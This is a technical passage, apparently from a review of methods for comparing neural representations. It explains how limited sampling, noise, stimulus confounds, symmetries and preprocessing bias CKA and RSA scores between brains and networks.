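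To find the size of the error, scale every unit to a variance of 1. The average squared correlation between two units of a large population is then 1/γ, where γ is the participation ratio. In a sample of d units, the average over all d² pairs is 1/d + (1 − 1/d)/γ, which is 1 + (γ − 1)/d times the population value. Each system contributes the square root of its own factor to the denominator, which gives the result of Chun and colleagues:

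$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{d_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{d_2}\right)}}$$

If one system is a fully measured network layer, its factor is 1 and only the recording's factor remains. The table shows the fraction of the true CKA that the debiased score recovers in this case.

| Participation ratio of the recorded region | 25 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
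|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The fraction doesn't depend on how similar the systems are. If a researcher compares twenty networks with the same recording, the same factor lowers all twenty scores, so their ranking stays the same apart from sampling error. Comparisons between brain regions are less reliable, because both γ and the number of electrodes can differ between them.

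In ordinary CKA, sampling too few stimuli raises the score, while sampling too few units lowers it. Chun and colleagues simulated pairs of systems whose true CKA is exactly 1, each consisting of random linear readouts of a 300-dimensional Gaussian stimulus. With 200 stimuli and 200 units per system, their formulas give about 0.62 for ordinary CKA and 0.40 for debiased CKA. Debiasing moves the score further from the true value here because the error from too few stimuli had offset part of the error from too few units.

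### Correcting for both

The estimator that Chun and colleagues propose leaves out both kinds of coincidence. Debiased CKA already averages only over different stimuli. The new estimator also averages only over different units, replacing each product of two Gram matrix entries from the same system, $K_{ij}K_{lm}$, with

$$\frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}x_{i\alpha}x_{j\alpha}\,x_{l\beta}x_{m\beta}$$

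where $x_{i\alpha}$ is the response of unit α to stimulus i and each Gram matrix has been divided by d. The numerator needs no such change if the two systems have different units. It does need it if the same neurons appear on both sides, as when a researcher compares two presentations of the same images to one animal.

They tested the estimator on recordings by Papale and colleagues (2025), who showed two monkeys more than 20,000 photographs. About 1,000 electrodes per animal covered three stages of visual processing: V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex (IT). They split the electrodes from one region in one animal into two disjoint sets, between which the true CKA should average 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave about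 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

Relative to the between-animal scores, ResNet18 and CORnet-S came about equally close to V1, V4 and IT. Their late layers matched IT less well than their early layers matched V1, but the two monkeys' IT recordings also matched each other less well than their V1 recordings did. The lower IT scores alone are therefore not good evidence that the networks are poor models of IT. The older estimators can't support this comparison for V4 and IT, because their values for those regions had not levelled off even with all the electrodes in use.

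An underestimated score can also be mistaken for a finding. Chun and colleagues used CKA to compare a region's responses to two categories of object, taking a low score as a sign that the region separates them. Debiased CKA was low even in V1, which would mean that the first stage of visual cortex already separates the categories, but the corrected score for V1 was near 1 for every pair.

The correction assumes that the measured units are random draws from a much larger population. Electrodes on an array meet this assumption only roughly, because they sit next to one another and each picks up several neurons. A network layer doesn't meet it when every unit is measured. Gröger and colleagues class the corrected score as having no guaranteed upper bound, and their simulations, built to study the width of fully measured layers, show why the correction would be unsuitable for such layers. When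 the units carry only independent noise, the true covariance between different units is zero, so the denominator estimates zero and the ratio can take almost any value. When the units also carry a few shared signals, the correction discards the private noise and should return a score near 1 however strong that noise is. This score is right for an infinite population, in which private noise averages out, but it doesn't describe the finite layer that was measured.

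### Which parts of the geometry disappear

The formula above gives the total loss without showing which features of the representation are lost. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the loss to individual components. An eigenvector of a centred Gram matrix is a pattern over the stimuli, such as "high for cats, low for vans", and its eigenvalue is the strength of that pattern. CKA is a weighted sum of how well the two systems' eigenvectors match:

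$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,a}\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\,\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}\,\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one system, and $\mu_a$ and $w_a$ are those of the other. With few neurons, each measured eigenvector mixes several true ones, so it overlaps less with its counterpart in the other system. Kang and colleagues call this delocalisation.

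The loss can be abrupt. When one component stands out against a background of equally weak ones, its measured eigenvector points partly towards the true one if the component is above a critical strength, which rises with the ratio of stimuli to neurons. Below that strength, the measured eigenvector is spread over the background, and its squared overlap with the true one is of order 1/n. A recording with too few neurons can therefore keep the dominant distinctions among the stimuli while losing the finer ones almost completely.

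Kang and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet18 layer responding to CIFAR-10 images, where they knew the full population. The measured overlaps matched the predictions. With few sampled units, CKA was misleadingly low even between the layer and a sample of itself. Their samples were random mixtures of all the units, which are easier to analyse than individually picked neurons but differ somewhat from what an electrode records.

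To recover the population score, they first assume that the true eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-1-\delta}$, and choose the δ that best explains the measured eigenvalues. The fitted spectrum determines how much blending to expect. They then search for the true overlaps that, once blended, best match the measured ones. Only the strongest components are recoverable, because the weak ones contribute too little to the measurements. The method treats the stimuli as fixed, so it estimates the similarity on those images, and it assumes that averaging over repeated trials has dealt with measurement noise.

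A common check is to plot CKA against the number of units and look for a plateau. This plot is hard to interpret because ordinary CKA rises with more units both when the recording is revealing real similarity and when unrelated patterns are becoming orthogonal.

### Noise that lowers the score

Irrelevant activity can distort CKA even when every unit is recorded. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to train networks that solve a task in unusual ways by penalising each new network for resembling a reference network. With CKA as the penalty, a network could keep the reference solution in some of its activity and still lower the penalty by filling the rest with irrelevant dynamics. They note that this can push CKA and RSA arbitrarily close to zero.

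For CKA the effect follows in a few lines. Let Y consist of all the units of X plus some extra units Z whose activity is uncorrelated with every unit of X over the stimuli. With everything centred, the Gram matrices add, so $K_Y=K_X+K_Z$. Since $X^\top Z=0$, the inner product of $K_X$ and $K_Z$ is zero, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|K_X\|_F^2}{\|K_X\|_F\sqrt{\|K_X\|_F^2+\|K_Z\|_F^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},\qquad r=\frac{\|K_Z\|_F}{\|K_X\|_F}=\frac{v_Z}{v_X}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_X}{\gamma_Z}}$$

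where v is the total variance and γ the participation ratio. As r grows, the score goes to zero, although Y contains an exact copy of X.

The ratio r depends on how concentrated the irrelevant activity is as well as on its variance. Take a representation with a participation ratio of 9 and add irrelevant activity of equal total variance. If that activity lies along one direction, r is 3 and CKA drops to 0.32. If it is spread evenly over 100 directions, r is 0.3 and CKA is still 0.96. A single strong fluctuation shared by many neurons therefore lowers CKA much more than the same amount of independent noise. It is also harder to remove, because it adds to the covariance between different units and stays in the denominator. Independent noise adds only to the self-pairs of units, which the estimator of Chun and colleagues leaves out. Shared fluctuations could partly explain the low IT score between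 monkeys, since IT responses varied more from trial to trial than responses in V1 or V4.

In the example of the cats and vans, suppose a copy of system A has a third unit that responds 4 above its average to the white cat and the black van and 4 below it to the other two pictures. This unit is uncorrelated with both kind and colour. The squared norm of the Gram matrix is 272 for the original units and 4,096 for the new one. The CKA between A and its enlarged copy is therefore √(272/4368), or 0.25, even though kind and colour are exactly as easy to read out from the copy as from A.

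Qian and Pehlevan avoided the problem by using linear predictivity, the fraction of one system's variance that a linear map from the other can explain. This score depends on which system predicts the other. The enlarged copy of A predicts A perfectly, whereas A explains only 20/84, or 24 percent, of the variance in the enlarged copy. They penalised the prediction from the new network to the reference, which irrelevant activity can't reduce. CCA would also have worked because it ignores how much variance a direction has, but that makes it vulnerable to Kornblith and colleagues' objections.

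Noise in the training data has a different effect, because it changes the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate data sets with independent noise and measured how well neighbours in one hidden layer predicted neighbours in the other. For a two-layer linear network they derived the correlation between the two learned representations. If s is the signal-to-noise ratio and a the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, then

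$$\rho=\frac{s}{s+\frac{1}{a-1}}\ \ (a>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{a\,s}{s+\frac{1}{1-a}}\ \ (a<1)$$

Cleaner data always make the networks more similar, but more training examples can make them less similar. With s = 10, the correlation is 0.53 at a = 0.7, falls to zero at a = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy example, and recovers to 0.91 at a = 2. Nonlinear networks and image classifiers showed the same dip in simulations. Umar and Laio chose a neighbour-based measure over CKA, so it is unclear how closely CKA would follow this curve. The dip depends on the number of training examples, so showing the trained networks more test images would not remove it. No correction should remove it either, because the networks have learned different things.

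### Noise that creates structure

The noise in the previous examples affected only one system. Noise that two systems share can raise the score. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) discusses work which found that the RDMs of different brain regions were highly similar when computed from the same trials, but not when computed from separate trials. The regions shared spontaneous fluctuations unrelated to the stimuli.

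Cai and colleagues themselves studied noise that different conditions within a single recording share. An fMRI scanner measures a slow blood response that peaks about six seconds after the neural activity and typically lasts more than twelve, so the responses to successive events overlap. Researchers disentangle them by regression. The recorded time series F is modelled as Gβ + ε, where each column of G describes when one condition occurred, β holds the activity patterns and ε is noise. The estimated patterns are

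$$\hat\beta=\beta+(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top\varepsilon$$

and if Σ is the covariance of the noise over time, the errors in the patterns have the covariance

$$B=(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top\,\Sigma\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1}$$

between conditions. When two conditions often occur close together, their columns in G overlap and their errors become correlated. This happens even if the scanner noise is completely random from moment to moment, because B is then still proportional to $(G^\top G)^{-1}$. The order of the task thus leaves an imprint on the RDM.

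They demonstrated the problem with data from a decision task that had 16 conditions, some of which tended to follow others. The RDM from the orbitofrontal cortex grouped the conditions into three clusters that matched the structure of the task. When they ran white noise through the same analysis, the similarities between conditions explained 84 percent of the variance in those from the real data (with a standard deviation of 12 points), so the clusters on their own are weak evidence that the region represents the task's structure.

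False structure also appeared without the regression. Cai and colleagues took scans of people at rest, treated them as if the 16-condition task had been running, and used the raw activity six seconds after each imaginary event. This time, the false structure appeared because fMRI noise at one moment resembles the noise a few seconds later. The predicted bias explained 51 percent of the variance.

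For RSA, this is more serious than a loss of precision. Unrelated systems score about zero when the noise is independent across stimuli. But two regions recorded during the same task can have nearly the same B, and their RDMs will then correlate even if neither region responds to the task. A theoretical model that encodes the order of the conditions will also fit noise. The most direct protection is to randomise the order thoroughly, and differently for each participant, which makes B more uniform.

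### Multiplying across runs

Noise also makes distances too large. For two conditions i and j measured over d voxels in the same run, the expected squared Euclidean distance is the true one plus

$$d\,(B_{ii}+B_{jj}-2B_{ij})$$

$B_{ij}$ is the variance of the error in the difference between the two patterns, summed over voxels, so it can't be negative. If it were the same for every pair of conditions, it would add a constant to all the squared distances and leave their correlation with another RDM unchanged, but unequal values distort RSA.

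A cross-validated distance removes the bias by using two separate runs. The researcher calculates the difference between the two patterns in each run, multiplies the two differences voxel by voxel, and adds up the products:

$$\tilde D_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(\hat\beta^{(1)}_{ik}-\hat\beta^{(1)}_{jk}\big)\big(\hat\beta^{(2)}_{ik}-\hat\beta^{(2)}_{jk}\big)$$

An ordinary squared distance multiplies each error by itself, which always gives a positive product. Here each error is multiplied by an independent error from the other run, so the product is as likely to be negative as positive.

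In system A, the white cat and the black cat differ by 0 on unit 1 and by 2 on unit 2, so the true squared distance is 4. Suppose each run adds an error of +1 or −1, with equal probability, to each difference. The squared difference within a run is then always 1 on unit 1, and 9 or 1 on unit 2, with an average of 5. The ordinary distance therefore averages 6. The cross-validated distance instead multiplies the differences from two runs. The product is +1 or −1 on unit 1, averaging 0, and 9, 3, 3 or 1 on unit 2, averaging 4, so the cross-validated distance averages 4, the true value. For two pictures that evoke identical patterns, the ordinary distance would always be 2, while the cross-validated distance would be −2, 0 or 2, averaging 0. Negative distances are due to sampling error, as are negative values of debiased CKA.

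Correlating patterns between runs only partly solves the problem. Cai and colleagues point out that multiplying patterns from different runs removes the bias from the numerator of the correlation, but noise still inflates the standard deviations in the denominator, so the similarities come out too low. A condition can even appear more similar to another condition than to itself. The cross-validated distance avoids this because it has no denominator.

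Both methods assume that errors are independent between runs, so they can't remove a distortion that recurs in every run. For example, responses that are close in time can mix in the same way in each run if a researcher uses raw activity and presents the conditions in a similar order each time. Both methods also need at least two runs with the same conditions, which some experiments don't have.

For those cases, Cai and colleagues offer Bayesian RSA, which infers the covariance between conditions directly from the time series, without first estimating activity patterns, and models the noise in each voxel. They tested it by adding signals with a known structure to resting-state scans, in a region of over 4,000 voxels, only about 4 percent of which responded. As the signal weakened, ordinary within-run RSA showed more of the false structure, and correlations between runs became smaller and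 noisier. Bayesian RSA reduced the bias substantially, though some remained when the signal was very weak.

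## How does the choice of stimuli change the answer?

Removing bias and noise brings a score closer to the value that unlimited, clean data would give, but that value still depends on the distribution the stimuli come from. Linear CKA, for example, is computed from covariances between units, which are averages over that distribution. Adding stimuli from the same distribution improves the estimate for that distribution but not for a different one. Error bars from resampling the stimuli don't account for a change of distribution either, because every resample comes from the original one.

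### Features that vary together

Suppose system C has a single unit that responds +1 to cats and −1 to vans, and system D has a single unit that responds +1 to white things and −1 to black things. The systems share no features. With one unit each, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the units, so it depends entirely on how many pictures of each kind the researcher shows.

| 100 pictures | White cats | Black cats | White vans | Black vans | Correlation | CKA |
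|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats mostly white | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Cats mostly black | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Cats always white | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

RSA on squared distances gives nearly the same values. A million pictures in the proportions of the second row would still give a score of 0.64, and debiasing wouldn't help because there is no sampling bias to remove. The direction of the association doesn't matter either. Only the balanced set shows that C and D respond to different things.

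With more categories, RSA can mislead under a looser condition. The distances between stimuli on one feature need only match their distances on the other. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a second-order confound. In the paper's example, one system represents how shiny objects are and another represents their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects and dogs differ from them in both, so the two RDMs match.

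### A pixel in place of a picture

They tested the idea in four studies, starting with two systems whose formulas they knew. In one system, the similarity of two inputs depended on the distance between them, and in the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The inputs were two clusters of 50 points in a plane. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters differed in both distance and angle, and the two systems' similarity matrices correlated strongly. When the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters were far apart but lay in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation was low.

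The second study used VGG-16, an image classifier, and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy normally and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They marked every image with a single pixel whose location depended only on the image's category. A search algorithm chose the ten locations so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the category distances in the normal network. A second copy, trained on the marked images, learned to rely on the pixel alone. It classified marked images perfectly and unmarked images at close to chance.

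On marked images, the RSA score between the two networks approached the score between two normally trained networks. On unmarked images, it was low. Even on marked images, it was much lower when the pixel locations were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances. Without this control, the high score could mean that all the networks build similar representations in that layer and differ only in how they use them. The researchers probably strengthened the effect by computing RSA scores on only the five images per category whose activity was closest to the category average, which left little variation within categories on which the networks could differ.

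In their third study, Dujmović and colleagues compared networks with existing recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 images in eight categories. This time the mark was a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels, placed according to the monkeys' RDM. A network that relied on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained on ordinary images. Eight categories give only 28 distances, and the search could adjust two coordinates per patch, so a good match is not very surprising. But they report similar results with the full RDM of 3,200 images.

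The fourth study is harder to dismiss because the researchers placed the pixels by hand, according to the category hierarchy, without using brain data. For example, pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. They trained networks on 818 images and compared them with human IT on 92 others, averaging over five arrangements of the pixels. The pixel networks again matched the brain data as well as a normally trained network did, whereas networks trained on randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Any feature whose differences roughly follow the category hierarchy could have the same effect, and colour, texture and shape all plausibly do.

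The brain recordings in the last two studies came from monkeys and people who had seen the images without the marks. These studies therefore show how easily an unrelated feature can reproduce a brain region's geometry, but they don't show a brain and a network responding to two confounded features of the same picture. They also don't show that confounds explain any published match, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. Finding the feature responsible for a match would be difficult in natural photographs, which contain so many candidates.

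One can also defend RSA by rejecting the premise that the pixel network has a different representation. According to holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations, not from its connection to things in the world. If so, two systems with matching RDMs have similar representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the match still appears with some stimuli and not others, and that holism leaves out what many researchers want to know, such as whether the visual system recognises objects by shape or by surface. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue, more practically, that a downstream decoder often needs only the geometry and not which neuron carries what. Dujmović and colleagues accept ignoring differences between neurons but not differences between stimulus features.

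Much of this dispute is about what "similar representations" means. The pixel network does not contradict the narrower claim that two systems arrange a particular set of stimuli similarly. Dujmović and colleagues say that their results do not discredit RSA itself, and they recommend comparing brain data with RDMs built from explicit hypotheses, such as the luminance of each image.

### Ninety-two pictures

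The 92 test images of the fourth study come from one of the field's most used stimulus sets. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it in 2008 to show a striking similarity between human and monkey IT. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* (Grootswagers and Robinson, 2021) found that over 35 publications were based on these stimuli and the fMRI and MEG responses to them.

Some images in the stimulus set are classified oddly, such as hair as a human body part and a cut-out figurine of a wolf as animate. More seriously, many of the animate pictures show faces, which look more alike than the inanimate pictures do. Studies with this set often find a strong split between animate and inanimate objects, but the split is less prominent in studies that control for such visual differences.

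Grootswagers and Robinson worry even more about the reuse of the recordings. When dozens of groups develop methods on one data set, some methods will succeed because of its peculiarities, and journals are more likely to publish the successes. They consider it reasonable to rank models on a common benchmark, but advise against relying on this data set alone, because its confounds can make a new analysis look better than it is.

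### When categories dominate

CKA faces a related problem whenever the stimuli fall into distinct categories. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a competition entry from 2026, explains it by splitting each representation matrix into X = M + W. Each row of M is the average pattern of that stimulus's category, and each row of W is the stimulus's deviation from the average. The deviations sum to zero within every category, so for centred data the cross terms vanish and

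$$Y^\top X=M_Y^\top M_X+W_Y^\top W_X$$

Suppose two systems have identical geometry between categories but unrelated deviations within them. Suppose also that both systems divide their variance in the same way, and that the category averages and the deviations lie along different directions. With unlimited stimuli, CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{1+s^2},\qquad s=\frac{v_W}{v_M}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_M}{\gamma_W}}$$

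where v is the variance and γ the participation ratio of each part. The table gives the result for ten equally distinct categories (so that $\gamma_M$ = 9) and deviations spread evenly over 100 directions.

| Share of variance between categories | CKA |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.99 |

Two systems can therefore score 0.92 even though they arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. If all the pictures come from a single category, M is the same in every row, so centring removes it and the same two systems score 0.

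The competition was the Re-Align Challenge, held in 2026 by a workshop on representational alignment. One group of entrants had to find the 20 vision models with the highest average CKA, and another had to find 1,000 images that would make the average CKA between models as low as possible. The winning images were all of dogs and their wild relatives. The winners started with 6,250 pictures and searched for the 1,000 that minimised CKA among 25 models. Across the full pool of about 141 models, the average CKA for these images was 0.446.

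This shows that the choice of stimuli can lower CKA, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing categories, because the entrants both restricted the images to dogs and searched for the most divisive ones. The runner-up's average CKA was also only 0.0045 higher. Restricting the images to dogs removed broad differences, such as those between dogs and cars, but left the differences between breeds. The candidate images covered 118 breeds and seven wild canids, each a class in ImageNet, the data set on which many of the models had learned to classify.

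The same team also won the other track. Its paper, *Dogs aren't Cars*, argues that CKA on mixed categories mainly measures shared competence at the task, citing as evidence that the most closely aligned models had the lowest capacity. It suggests that small models lack the capacity to develop idiosyncratic representations, so they rely on the category distinctions that every competent classifier needs. A rival entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, instead attributes high alignment to similar architectures. It reached an average CKA of 0.729 with a group made up mostly of closely related convolutional networks. Testing small models with different architectures would help separate the two explanations, because small models with related architectures fit both.

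The winners recommend evaluating CKA on semantically uniform stimuli. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the difference between dogs and cars is part of what a vision model represents. A researcher who knows the categories can instead report two scores, one computed from the category averages and the other from the deviations from those averages.

### From one data set to another

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether comparisons between models on one data set hold on others. They used 64 vision models and 23 data sets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical images. For each data set, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, producing a list of 2,016 scores. They then correlated the lists from different data sets.

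The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so pairs of models that are relatively similar on one data set tend to be relatively similar on another. But a correlation of 0.756 means that the pairs' scores on one data set account for only about 57 percent of the variance in their scores on another. It also doesn't measure the size of the scores, which shifted between data sets. Pairs with middling average scores varied the most.

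How well the ordering transferred depended mainly on the models' training objective. It was most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent when one model had learned to classify labelled images and the other to match images with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that both of these objectives tie a model to particular semantic categories, which may be missing from a new data set. Another explanation they offer is that the layers they used for self-supervised models may be further from those models' task behaviour. Architecture had little effect. The effects of training objective and training data are hard to separate, however, because all the models trained on the largest data sets were image-text models.

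Correlations were also higher between data sets of the same type than between data sets of different types, and medical images and photographs of aircraft correlated weakly with almost everything else. A result from ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to medical scans, even if it holds on several other collections of everyday photographs.

These results also qualify the claim about categories by showing that shared competence alone does not produce high CKA. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate classifiers with low similarity on ImageNet. The formula above allows for this, because perfect agreement about categories raises CKA very little when categories account for a small share of the variance. On single-subject data sets, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate models were dissimilar. Whether good models converge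 thus depends partly on the data set researchers use to test for it.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Some of the similarity between two systems may already be present in the stimuli, as the scores of the untrained language models suggested. Cui and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose removing this part before comparing the systems. If $K_0$ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs, the adjusted matrix for each system is

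$$K'=K-\alpha K_0$$

with α chosen by linear regression so that $K_0$ explains as much of K as possible. CKA on the adjusted matrices is called dCKA. For two ResNets with random weights it was 0.43, well below the value for a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it, which is the ordering one would want.

The method can also remove something that both systems really represent. Take systems A and B from the cats and vans example, where A responds more strongly to the kind of object and B to its colour. Let k = (1, 1, −1, −1) mark the kind of each picture and c = (1, −1, 1, −1) its colour. The centred Gram matrices are then

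$$\bar K_A=4kk^\top+cc^\top,\qquad \bar K_B=kk^\top+4cc^\top$$

In raw pixels, a white cat differs from a black cat mainly in brightness, so suppose that $K_0=cc^\top$. The regression removes the colour term from both systems and leaves only multiples of $kk^\top$. The adjusted score is 1, up from an ordinary CKA of 0.47, so the systems look identical, but only because the regression removed the feature they weighted differently. If a system responded only to colour, the regression would leave nothing to compare.

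The adjustment can also miss a confound. A single pixel barely changes the distance between two images, so regressing out pixel similarity would leave the confound in the CIFAR-10 experiment almost untouched. The method works best when the researcher knows which similarity to remove and is sure that the systems aren't supposed to represent it. Raw pixel similarity is a sensible choice when comparing a trained network with a random one, but regressing it out could remove much of the signal when comparing early visual areas, which respond to local contrast and edges.

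### Symmetric stimuli

Confounds in the stimuli mostly make different systems look alike. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which systems that perform the same task look different.

Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to directions around a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a linear readout can still recover the stimulus direction perfectly, whatever the value of φ. If all directions are equally common and equally important, there is no reason to prefer any particular φ.

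Consider four test stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When φ is 0, each stimulus activates a single neuron, and the inner product between any two patterns is zero. When φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring stimuli have one active neuron in common. In general the inner product between neighbours is

$$\rho(\varphi)=\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

which ranges from 0 to 0.5. On these four stimuli, linear CKA between the two arrangements is $2/\sqrt6$, or 0.82. RSA has no value at all, because when φ is 0 all the distances are equal and there is nothing to correlate.

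CKA and RSA with Euclidean distance ignore rotations of the activity patterns, but turning the preferred directions usually doesn't amount to such a rotation. The similarity matrix stays the same only when turning them does rotate the patterns, as in networks designed to respect the symmetry. The correction by Cui and colleagues can't remove this problem in general.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The hidden neurons settled into an approximately regular arrangement around the circle, with a different φ in each network. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in φ grew (correlation −0.91), while reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with φ (0.03).

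The effect should be weaker in large networks. With n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, and equally broad tuning, the largest change in the cosine between two patterns is

$$\Delta=\frac2n\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

This is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.025 for sixteen. But narrower tuning brings the effect back, and so can learning. In some simulations, 15 neurons collapsed into four groups, with the neurons in each group sharing the same preferences. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that CKA depends on the starting angle of rotated images in three standard pretrained vision models. They caution that this doesn't make the different angles functionally equivalent for those models, which probably process an upright object differently from a sideways one.

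The sensitivity is useful for studying whether neurons respond to single features or to mixtures, where one wants to distinguish φ = 0 from φ = 45 degrees, but it is a fault when the question is whether two networks can do the same things. Designing a score that ignores the symmetry requires knowing what the symmetry is, which is often unclear in natural images.

### Choosing better stimuli

The most direct way to prevent a confound is to vary the suspected features independently, as in the balanced set of cats and vans. This works well when the researcher has a specific alternative in mind, such as texture instead of shape. It can't rule out features that nobody thought of, and the number of stimuli grows quickly with the number of features. Covering every combination of ten two-valued features takes 1,024 stimuli, even with only one per combination. The independent combinations may also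 be unfamiliar to both systems. A score on such images reflects which features the systems use, but it may be a poor estimate of how similarly they arrange ordinary photographs, where the features vary together.

Using several data sets is easier, and Dujmović and colleagues recommend it along with more varied ways of sampling. If the score changes a lot between sets, a general claim of similarity is unsafe. A stable score is less conclusive, because collections of natural photographs tend to have the same confounds. In nearly all of them, animals differ from vehicles in outline, texture and background. The data sets should therefore differ in visual structure. Sampling one kind of image more densely is also useful, because it changes which stimuli are neighbours in mutual kNN.

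A third approach is to select stimuli for which models make different predictions, which Golan and colleagues call "controversial stimuli". These are particularly useful for comparing several models with a brain, because the models can't all fit the brain data equally well. The resulting scores should not be treated as a measure of average similarity, because the researcher chose the stimuli to separate the models.

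Image selection can also overfit to the models used to guide it. In the dog competition, an early image set scored 0.584 (one minus the average CKA, so higher is better) on the 11 models that guided the search, but only 0.547 on the full pool. A second search, guided by 25 more varied models, scored lower on its own models (0.559) but higher on the full pool (0.554).

The measure of disagreement also needs care. Re-Align's *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* reduced each network's activity to its first 16, 32 or 64 principal components and scored each image by the cosine distance between its coordinates in different networks. But the third component of one network may not correspond to the third component of another, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. The image rankings from the three reductions hardly correlated, with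 only one pair reaching about 0.15. The entrants interpret this as each reduction capturing a different aspect of disagreement, but comparing coordinates that don't correspond could produce the same result.

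## How do centring, scaling and the distance measure change the result?

Even with the stimuli fixed, a researcher makes several choices before computing a score. Researchers typically average activations over image positions or tokens, subtract each unit's mean, divide each unit by its standard deviation, rescale each pattern, reduce the number of dimensions and then pick a distance measure. Many analyses skip or reorder some of these steps. The table shows which scores change when a researcher applies one step alone.

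| Step | Scores that change | Scores that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average over positions or tokens | all | none |
| Centre each unit | RSA with cosine or correlation distance; mutual kNN with cosine neighbours | RSA and mutual kNN with Euclidean distance; CKA, CCA and Procrustes, which already include centring |
| Divide each unit by its standard deviation | all except CCA | CCA |
| Subtract each pattern's mean over units | all except RSA with correlation distance | RSA with correlation distance |
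| Divide each pattern by its length | RSA and mutual kNN with Euclidean distance; CKA, CCA, Procrustes | RSA with cosine or correlation distance; mutual kNN with cosine neighbours |
| Keep only the largest principal components | all, though often slightly | none |

Pooling, which here means averaging over positions, changes every score because it discards information about where features appear. A convolutional layer applies the same feature detectors, called channels, at every position in an image. After pooling, an image with an edge on the left can have the same pattern as one with that edge on the right.

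With language models, researchers must also decide what each row of the matrix represents. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives every token position its own row, whereas Tang and colleagues used only the last token of each probe. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a model's activity on clean and altered versions of the same text, cut to 128 tokens. If an alteration changes how the text splits into tokens, the rows no longer line up, and the CKA score reflects both the new token boundaries and any change in the representation.

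Pooling also affects the later steps. Suppose a channel's activation has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across stimuli at each of 100 positions, and varies independently between positions. Its average over positions still has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.1. Pooling therefore makes the mean profile (the pattern of average activation across units) ten times larger relative to the differences between stimuli. The effect is weaker for real images because activations at neighbouring positions are correlated.

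### Moving the origin

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two patterns as seen from the origin, so it depends on where the origin is. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to the first unit of both gives (11, 0) and (10, 1), whose cosine is 110/(11√101), or about 0.995. The Euclidean distance between them is √2 before and after the shift.

The shift can also reorder the similarities. A third pattern, (−1, 0), initially points in the opposite direction to the first. After the shift it is (9, 0) and the two point in the same direction, so the least similar pair becomes the most similar.

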